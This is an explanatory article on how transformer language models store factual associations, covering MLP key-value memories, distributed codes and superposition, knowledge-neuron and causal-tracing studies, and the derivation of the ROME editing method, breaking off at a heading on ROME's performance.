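# Are facts in language models stored as patterns of co-activation, and how low is their effective rank?

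## What does it mean for a fact to be stored in a pattern of activity?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. Training on large amounts of text adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until the model predicted the right word. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (France, capital, Paris), and they have spent years looking for what corresponds to it in the network.

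Two claims about how language models store facts often appear together. The first is that a model stores a fact in many units that are active together, rather than in a single unit. The second is that the activations involved have a low effective rank, which means roughly that they occupy few of the available dimensions. Neither claim implies the other, and separate lines of research address each. Understanding them requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

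### From prompt to prediction

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. "The capital of France is" has five tokens, so five vectors pass side by side through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer makes two additions:

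new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block has several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight the current position should give to itself and to every earlier position, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary to get a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

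In the example, "France" is at one position and the answer has to appear after another, so information must move between them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), one of the few studies to trace this prompt, used 47 countries and GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. MLP blocks in layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 built up the vector at the country's position. Seven attention heads in layers 14 to 21 then attended from "is" to the country and raised the score of its capital. On this account, the stream at "France" already contains information from which the heads can extract "Paris".

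Other models show a different order of events. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that attention heads in GPT-2 Small carry the country itself to the final position, where it becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. *MicroLens* (2026) reports a similar sequence in the newer Gemma-3-4B. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" appears at the final position at layer 23 and "Austin" only at layer 26. Models also differ in which blocks contribute most to recall. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early attention blocks contribute more than MLP blocks in Qwen-based models, the reverse of the pattern in GPT and Llama models. Even so, most of the argument about how models store facts has been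 about MLP blocks, because their arithmetic closely resembles that of a memory.

### The MLP block as a memory

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Neuron i has an input weight vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. Its activation aᵢ is the dot product of kᵢ with the incoming vector h, after a nonlinear function σ such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The block adds up the output vectors, each in proportion to its neuron's activation (leaving out constant terms):

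MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

A key-value memory works in almost the same way. It compares a query with a list of keys and returns a blend of the associated values, weighted by how well each key matched. Others had already noticed this resemblance when Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what the memories contain in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on text from Wikipedia. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated it most and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, some output vectors also helped predict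 the next token. For up to 3.5% of neurons, the token that the output vector scored highest was the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

That makes a neuron look like a row in a lookup table. Other figures from the same study fit this picture less well. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, which is hundreds at a time. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron did agree with its layer, the predicted token was a very common word, such as "the" or "of", in 60% of cases. However, the inputs were ordinary Wikipedia sentences, not tests of factual recall, and a neuron may be active without contributing anything to the answer.

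Many newer models add a gate, a second dot product that multiplies each activation. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the key-value reading still holds with a gate, because the output is still a weighted sum of the vectors vᵢ. When they kept only the ten neurons with the largest activations in a middle layer, again on general text, those neurons reproduced 16% of the variance in the block's output for Gemma-2-2B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of what these blocks add to the stream therefore depends on neurons outside the top ten.

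The word "key" has two uses. For Geva and colleagues, every neuron has its own key, the vector kᵢ, and makes its own small update to the stream. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) contrasts this with a later reading by Meng and colleagues, in which all the activations in the block together form one key, and the block's whole output is the value that key retrieves. The equation is the same under both readings, so we can't tell from the equation alone whether a fact is stored in one neuron or in the full pattern. Below, "key" and "value" are used as Meng and colleagues use them.

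### Storage and expression

Strictly speaking, a model stores only its weights. Patterns of activity exist only while the network processes a prompt. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) made the same point about the much smaller networks of its day: "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The network can only re-create them, and it can do so because learning has changed the strengths of its connections. A more careful version of "the fact is stored as a pattern" would be that the weights make the prompt evoke a certain pattern, which in turn evokes "Paris".

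The distinction between storage and expression matters when interpreting experiments. Researchers study expression, the activity through which a fact reaches the output, when they record or silence neurons, and they intervene on storage when they edit weights. The same weights can help store thousands of facts while only a few of those facts are being expressed, so a simple result about activations may not hold for the weights.

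Researchers also dispute whether "fact" is the right word for what the weights hold. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that MLP weights contain "token expression patterns", regularities about which words follow which, and that these do not amount to knowledge. If an edit makes a model name Rome as the capital of Canada, they expect the model also to name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, but the edits they tested failed this requirement. A survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, uses a less demanding, behavioural standard, under which a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. That standard is enough for asking how many units an answer depends on, but it does not settle whether the weights hold knowledge.

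### Three hypotheses and a four-neuron code

Suppose the activity behind "Paris" does pass through MLP neurons. In the simplest arrangement, each fact would have its own neuron, such as one that is active only for France's capital. Each fact could instead have a small dedicated set of neurons. Niu and colleagues attribute a view like this to Dai and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that one relational fact can be localised to two to five MLP neurons. The remaining option is a distributed code, which Hinton and colleagues define as one in which each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

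Both a dedicated set and a distributed code involve several neurons being active together, but only a distributed code shares neurons between facts. For example, four neurons can represent six countries if each country activates a different pair (1 means active, 0 inactive).

| Country | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
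| Egypt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peru | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron fires for three countries. Neuron 1 alone cannot distinguish France from Japan or Egypt, but only France activates both neurons 1 and 2. A later unit can therefore compute a score for "Paris" by adding the activations of those two neurons. France scores 2, Japan, Egypt, Peru and Kenya score 1 because each shares one neuron with France, and Norway scores 0. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates France from the rest, and the same method works for the other five capitals.

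If we set neuron 1 to zero, which researchers call ablation, only neuron 2 remains active for France, and Paris, Lima and Nairobi tie with a score of 1. The same kind of tie occurs for Japan and Egypt. Peru, Kenya and Norway don't use neuron 1, so they are unaffected. Losing one neuron therefore damages three facts but fully erases none. With a single neuron per fact, the same ablation would erase one fact and leave the rest intact. With a dedicated pair for each country (twelve neurons in all), losing one neuron would weaken the right capital but leave it ahead by 1 to 0. An ablation that fails to remove a fact is therefore weak evidence for a distributed code, since a dedicated set with some redundancy gives the same result.

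Sharing neurons lets a network represent more countries with the same number of neurons. Four neurons can represent four countries if each neuron stands for one, six if each pair does, and sixteen if every combination of on and off counts. Sharing also causes what the network learns about one thing to affect similar things. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections from all the neurons active for "chimpanzee". Many of these neurons are also active for "gorilla", so the change makes the network more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions too. This generalisation is useful if it is correct, but otherwise it is interference between memories.

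This is consistent with the finding that particular layers matter more than others for recalling facts. Hinton and colleagues described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". For example, a model could store facts about countries in a few layers and still use a distributed code within each.

### Two senses of co-activation

Co-activation can mean that units are active together on one input. It can also mean that their activities rise and fall together over many inputs, which correlation measures. The two meanings are easily confused, but the six-country code shows that one kind of co-activation can occur without the other.

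If all six countries occur equally often, each neuron is active half the time. Neurons 1 and 2 are active together only for France, which occurs one time in six. If they were independent, they would be active together one time in four. The covariance is 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12 and the variance of each neuron is 1/4, so the correlation is −1/3. By symmetry, any two of the four neurons have this same correlation. Every country is represented by two neurons firing together, yet no two neurons are positively correlated. A researcher who searched this network for groups of positively correlated neurons would find none and might wrongly conclude that each neuron encodes information on its own.

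The correlation also depends on the choice of prompts. If half of the prompts concern France and the other five countries share the rest equally, the correlation between neurons 1 and 2 rises to about +0.05, although the network hasn't changed. A positive correlation is also weak evidence by itself, because two neurons may both respond to formal prose, for example, without either helping to recall a capital. To show that a fact is stored in a pattern of activity, we need to find neurons that are active together on a single input, and evidence that the output depends on their joint activity.

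### Neurons, directions and superposition

What counts as a "single unit" also depends on the choice of axes. The activations of four neurons form a point in a four-dimensional space with one axis per neuron, but we can choose other axes. If the first new axis lies halfway between those of neurons 1 and 2, and the other three are at right angles to it, France has the value √2 on the first axis and zero on the others. Although the activations are the same, the pattern over two neurons is now a single number on one axis.

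In *Distributed Representations* (2023), an informal note, Olah calls a code trivially distributed if it is only a rotated version of a code with one unit per item. Whether such a rotation matters depends on the part of the network. One could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and add to it, without changing the model's behaviour (Elhage et al., 2021), so it makes little sense to ask whether one of its coordinates holds a fact. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. It uses "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, and supposes that each feature has its own direction in activation space. The architecture encourages these directions to line up with individual neurons but doesn't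 guarantee it, so a feature's direction may coincide with one neuron or run across hundreds.

No rotation can give each of the six countries its own axis, because there are more countries than dimensions. Two countries can each have their own axis only if their patterns are at right angles, which here means that they share no neuron. France and Norway meet this condition, but no third country's pattern is at right angles to both. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, on a large scale, by letting the features' directions overlap. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Superposition would also explain why so many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as most of those studied by Geva and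 colleagues seem to.

Overlapping patterns interfere with each other, and the interference stays low only while few features are active at once. If France and Norway are present together, all four neurons fire and every capital scores 2. Japan and Kenya together produce the same pattern, so the two pairs can't be told apart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw the effect of this constraint when they trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

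Olah distinguishes superposition from another kind of distributed representation, which he calls composition. In composition, a network might have some neurons for colours and others for shapes, and represent a red square by activating one of each. Likewise, the pattern for France could be a sum of meaningful parts, such as being a country and being in Europe. The six-country code has no such parts, and neuron 1 doesn't represent anything that France, Japan and Egypt have in common. Both kinds of code would produce co-activation, but only a compositional one would let a researcher understand the pattern piece by piece.

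### The two claims

The co-activation claim is that, for a typical fact, the joint state of several units determines the object, that these units also take part in other facts, and that no single unit identifies the fact. This claim needs a stated set of axes, normally the MLP neurons, because rotating the axes can change whether it holds. The low-rank claim concerns the matrix formed by stacking the activation vectors that a set of many facts evokes. It holds that the matrix's effective rank, a continuous count of the dimensions it uses, is far smaller than the number available. Rotating the axes does not change the effective rank.

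Facts can be stored as patterns of co-activation without having low rank, and vice versa. The six-country code is distributed and uses all four of its dimensions. A distributed code can also have low rank. Suppose a hundred countries are arranged on a ten-by-ten grid, with fifty neurons firing in proportion to the row number and another fifty in proportion to the column number. The activity of any one neuron narrows the country down to ten candidates, and a row neuron and a column neuron together identify it, so the code is distributed. Yet the hundred neurons use only two dimensions. A single neuron with a hundred distinct levels of activity would need just one dimension and involve no co-activation.

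## Where did researchers first locate facts in GPT-style models?

The search began with BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, whereas GPT models use only the words that came before. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the individual MLP neurons responsible for the answer. A year later, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts through GPT-2 XL and reported which layers and token positions mattered. The claim that facts are stored as patterns of co-activation is compatible with the GPT-2 result but conflicts with a strong reading of the BERT result.

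### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, nearly 37,000 in all. Many of them are active when the model fills in "Dublin", and some of those respond only to grammar or sentence length. To find the ones that affect the answer, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, a general method for dividing up the credit for a network's output. Suppose that a neuron has activation a at the gap, and let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is x instead. The neuron's score is

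Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from silent to its normal activation, and the integral adds up the small changes in probability along the way. (Dai and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps.) The slope at the normal activation alone could mislead, because it is close to zero for a neuron whose effect has already levelled off.

Written this way, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when that one neuron is set to zero. The formula therefore measures the effect of each neuron separately. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, both score close to zero, so a short list of high-scoring neurons doesn't show that the rest are uninvolved.

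A neuron's high score on one sentence may reflect the sentence's wording as well as the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore expressed each fact in several ways, using 34 relations with about nine templates each, which produced 253,448 prompts about 27,738 facts. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only those that recurred across most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had two, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, and (Kuwait, continent, Asia) had four.

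The average of 4.13 neurons per fact depends on a threshold that Dai and colleagues chose. They first required a neuron to appear in 70% of the wordings, then raised or lowered that requirement for each relation until the average number of neurons fell between two and five. A looser requirement would have given more neurons per fact, so the average doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

The interventions by Dai and colleagues are better evidence. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons picked only for being highly active made almost no difference (falls of 1.5% and 1.3%), so the attribution method clearly found neurons that matter. But these are relative changes. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero would lower a probability of 50% to about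 35%, so the model would still give the answer most of its original probability.

The neurons also responded to more than the subject's name. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web and hid a word in each. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both the subject and the object and the hidden word was the object, compared with 0.019 when it mentioned the subject without the object.

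Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So nearly a third of the neurons for one capital also help with another, and those neurons may have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin. This overlap rules out the idea that each fact has a single neuron of its own. It is consistent with each fact having a small, mostly dedicated set of neurons, which is roughly what Niu and colleagues call the knowledge neuron thesis. It is also consistent with a distributed code in which the method found only the few strongest neurons.

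### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues damaged the model's information about the subject, rather than scoring neurons, and then tested which internal states could restore the answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record the vector at every layer and token position. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The model retains the information that the sentence asks for a city but loses most of the information about which landmark it concerns. In the last run, they add the same noise but replace the vector at one layer and position with its clean copy, then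 let the model continue. The vector's indirect effect is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises compared with the corrupted run. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which vectors can restore the answer.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The average probability of the right token was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. The gap of about 18.6 percentage points, called the total effect, is the most that a restoration would normally recover. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, or almost half. This site was a new finding. There was another strong site in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model's prediction is computed from there.

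They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, while attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in ten layers around layer 32 brought the probability back to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

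Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLP blocks were necessary. They restored a clean vector at the subject but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while restoring vectors from higher layers mostly still did. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values had no such effect. This suggests that the model needs the computation in the MLP blocks between those layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP block adds some remembered properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle blocks could store any fact, and tested the idea by editing the weights of a single block.

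Individual prompts sometimes differed from the average. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player", and the model's answer about where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered did not depend on "Electric". When the model's confidence was low, sometimes no part of the subject's name stood out.

### What a trace leaves open

Causal tracing restores whole vectors. Each MLP block in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so a window of ten layers covers 64,000 of them. Restoring the window would repair the answer whether one of those neurons held the fact or thousands held it jointly, so tracing can't distinguish a single neuron from the full pattern of activations. It also doesn't measure effective rank, which is a property of the vectors for many facts taken together, because a trace measures only how much one vector matters for one fact.

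Some newer models use a mixture of experts, which lets researchers test parts smaller than a whole layer. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, first found a layer where restoring the output brought back the right answer, then restored its experts' contributions separately. They did this at the last token of the prompt and checked their results on 128 facts per model that they had not used to choose the layer or the expert.

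In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for about half of the layer's average effect. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8, the most promising single expert did worse than the other active expert, but the pair the router chose did better than other pairs. Traces of whole layers had shown a clear recovery in both models and did not reveal this difference. Each expert is a network of many neurons, so even the Qwen result is far from isolating a single neuron.

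Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, consider causal tracing and integrated gradients too imprecise for mixture-of-experts models. Their alternative uses questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. They looked for experts that the router favoured when the answer was right, switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked the questions again. The models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, then failed on more than 40% of the questions. They could still answer the rest without the identified experts. The method also applies only to facts that a model recalls unreliably, which Bandarkar and colleagues expect to be easier to localise than well-known ones.

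### From the subject to the answer

If the important MLP activity is at the subject, the model still has to move the answer to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". It mainly used attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another over a range of layers.

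Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

The vector at the last subject token also changes from layer to layer. To track this, Geva and colleagues compared it with the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and took the 50 best matches. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 were words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Geva and colleagues call this buildup of related words subject enrichment. Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP blocks at this position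 reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Causal tracing also found that MLP blocks were important, but these results place much of their contribution in earlier layers.

In the last step, attention extracts the requested attribute. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention block wrote an update to the last position, and the token that best matched this update was the model's answer. MLP blocks did so for 31.3%. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention blocks had to select it from many candidates rather than copy the most prominent word.

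Attention heads may also store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer, and about 150 heads had such links. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a head in GPT-2 Small that can produce a country's capital from the country's embedding alone, although the study attributes the main role in turning "France" into "Paris" to a deep MLP block.

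Because of enrichment, activity at the subject is not specific to one fact. The same vector at "Iron Man" has to support answers about films, comics and characters, so a co-activation pattern recorded there belongs to the subject and all its attributes rather than to one triple. Enrichment also helps explain why the BERT and GPT-2 results differ. Dai and colleagues looked for fact-related neurons at the gap, where BERT makes its prediction, and found most of them in the top layers. Meng and colleagues found the strongest MLP effects at the subject, in GPT-2's middle layers. The two studies used different models and also examined different stages of recall.

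### Do knowledge neurons store facts or route them?

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) makes the more basic objection that integrated gradients may pick out neurons that strongly influence the prediction but store nothing about the fact. Balogh found that 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small seem to do general-purpose work, and called them routing neurons. Some track how predictable the text is, others push the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "in", and others suppress wrong candidates.

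Balogh applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of each 20 were routing neurons, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight routing neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from Paris to Jupiter. A neuron that scores highly for nearly every prompt carries very little information about which fact the model is recalling, although sharing neurons is compatible with storing facts, since a distributed code also reuses them.

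The knockout results were also the opposite of what would be expected if the neurons stored facts. When Balogh set a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. The same kind of intervention had lowered the probability in BERT.

It is unclear how far this undermines the original result. Balogh reports no filtering across paraphrases, but such a filter might not have helped, because a neuron that responds to every prompt also responds to every wording of one fact. More importantly, Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so their method wasn't picking out the same few neurons in BERT every time. Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts or route them.

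The choice of layer also matters, because *Interpreting Key Mechanisms* found that the last layer tends to suppress correct predictions in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models. Removing influential neurons from that layer could therefore raise the probability of the right answer, even if neurons in other layers do store facts. Under Dai and colleagues' formula, removing a neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. If removing 20 top-ranked neurons together raises it instead, either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking included neurons with large effects in either direction.

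Balogh also tested whether the rest of the block could produce the answers. Summing the contributions of the remaining 3,040 or so neurons brought the right token into the top ten for only 18 of 160 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. Balogh describes the knowledge as "entangled" across these neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that they hold the facts jointly. A simpler explanation, which Balogh also gives, is that attention has usually delivered the answer before the last MLP block acts. That would make this block a poor place to look for stored facts of either kind. The study is a good reason to check attributed neurons for general-purpose roles, but with 20 prompts and one layer of a small model, it can't settle what MLP neurons do at the subject.

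### Newer models

The two sites that Meng and colleagues found also appear in other models. They saw a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though attention in the first few layers was more prominent there. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found an early site, mainly in MLP blocks at the last subject token, and a late attention site in both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found the same two sites in LLaDA and Dream, two masked diffusion models, which fill in a blanked-out answer over several steps and can attend in both directions. The peak at the early site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that the models predicted with similar confidence.

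The early site doesn't seem to depend on MLP blocks. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in Mamba, a non-transformer language model with neither attention nor MLP blocks, and found strong effects at the end of the subject and at the end of the prompt. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, to avoid giving the model unnatural embeddings. Unlike MLP blocks in transformers, however, no component of Mamba had strong effects only at the early site.

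The roles of MLP and attention blocks are less certain in Qwen models. Choe and colleagues traced 100 facts in each of 17 models and found that early attention matters more than MLP blocks in Qwen-based models, but this result depends on the test. Restoring early attention outputs had a large effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. When they severed the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated, the recovery shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. They attribute the small drop to information flowing around a severed attention block by other routes. When they zeroed the block outputs, early attention again looked important.

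Another possible reading is that early attention in Qwen gathers the tokens of a name into its last token, as in earlier work noted by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Blocking early attention would then damage recall wherever the model stores its facts. Park and Jo also saw an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but judged it secondary to the MLP effect.

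Hochman and colleagues also asked how many layers must process the subject for a model to recall a fact. They used 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. First they froze the subject's vector partway through the model and found the earliest layer at which they could do so without losing the answer. This was between layers 4 and 5 on average in LLaMA and around layer 8 in Qwen. Then they looked for layers that the model could skip. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed candidate layers the vectors for Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Most facts needed several layers, but not always consecutive ones, and 79% of the paths in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

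For about 80% of facts in each model, the search also found an alternative set of layers that could produce the answer, usually with more layers and deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to think of a fact as located in particular MLP layers, though they acknowledge that the model may never use these alternative paths when it runs without intervention. Their result describes how recall is spread over layers but not how many neurons take part within each one, so a fact could need five layers and still depend on a single neuron in each.

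## Does a successful edit show where or how a fact is stored?

Causal tracing changes a model's activity on one prompt but not its weights. Because a model stores what it learns in its weights, Meng and colleagues edited those next. If a middle MLP block works as a memory, a small change to its weights should be able to change the model's output for the Space Needle's location to Paris without changing its output for other landmarks. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), often does this. ROME's formula treats the key for a fact as a pattern over thousands of neurons, even though ROME is usually described as a method for localised facts.

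### Deriving the edit

The second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, has one column for each neuron, which is that neuron's output vector. When the neurons' activations form the key k, the block writes the value Wk. Suppose that the block stores many such pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. ROME assumes that training has found the W that brings WK as close as possible to V, measured by squared error. Such a W satisfies

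WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. To store a new fact, we want a matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v for the key k exactly and still fits the old pairs as closely as possible. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting one equation from the other removes V, so we don't need to know the old values. If we write C for KKᵀ and multiply by its inverse, we get

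Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk = v then fixes Λ as (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Meng and colleagues obtained k by running the subject's name through the model after various short random texts and averaging the activations at the name's last token. They estimated C from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, including ordinary words as well as names. They found v by searching for a block output at "Needle" that would make the model answer "Paris", while penalizing changes to what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a". In GPT-2 XL they edited layer 18, and each edit took about two seconds.

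The formula ensures that Ŵk = v even if W was never the best fit to any set of memories, and the search has already chosen a v that produces the desired answer. The edited model therefore says "Paris" when given the original prompt. Other prompts are a better test, because the edit should carry over to new wordings of the same fact without changing answers about other subjects.

### Co-activation in the formula

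Each entry of C is the sum, over all sampled inputs, of the product of two neurons' activations. The entry is large when both neurons are often strongly active on the same input. In GPT-2 XL, C is a 6,400 by 6,400 matrix covering every pair of neurons in the block. Its entries are not correlations, because the calculation doesn't subtract each neuron's average activation. In the six-country code, for example, neurons 1 and 2 have a positive entry in C because they fire together for France, although their correlation is negative.

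Two neurons are enough to show what C does. Suppose that both are active to a similar degree and usually fire together, and that the subject we want to edit activates only neuron 1:

C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and k = (1, 0)

The inverse of C is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so C⁻¹k is (1, −0.8) divided by 0.36. For any input x, the edit changes the block's output by v − Wk multiplied by a strength:

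strength(x) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

The factor 0.36 cancels, leaving x₁ − 0.8x₂. If we left out C, the strength would be just x₁.

| Input | Strength with C | Strength without C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), both neurons active | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0, 1), only neuron 2 active | −0.8 | 0 |

Without C, every input that activates neuron 1 would receive the full edit. With C, the common inputs that activate both neurons receive only a fifth of it, because the edit changes the output vectors of both neurons, even though the subject activates only neuron 1. The edit also has a large effect on inputs that activate neuron 2 alone, but C implies that such inputs are rare or weak. Using C reduces the edit's squared strength, averaged over all inputs, from 1 to 0.36.

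ROME is therefore local to a layer and a token position, but not to a neuron. But its success doesn't show that facts have a distributed code. If each fact had its own neuron and no two of these neurons ever fired together, C would be diagonal and k would have a single non-zero entry. The same formula would then change one column of W, and the edit would still work.

### The rank of an edit

The "rank-one" in the method's name describes the change to the weights. This change, Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, is a column multiplied by a row, so its output is always a multiple of Λ. It therefore has rank one for any fact and any model.

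The low-rank claim is about the activation vectors that many facts evoke. If a block with a thousand neurons stores a thousand facts, and all the keys are equally long and at right angles to each other, the keys use every dimension equally. Their effective rank is then 1,000, the highest possible. Replacing one fact's value still takes only a rank-one change, though replacing all thousand values could take a change of rank 1,000.

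The formula assumes that the keys span every dimension, since otherwise C would have no inverse. This doesn't count against the low-rank claim, because some dimensions may carry so little activity that they barely add to the effective rank, and because C comes from ordinary text rather than a set of facts.

### How well ROME works

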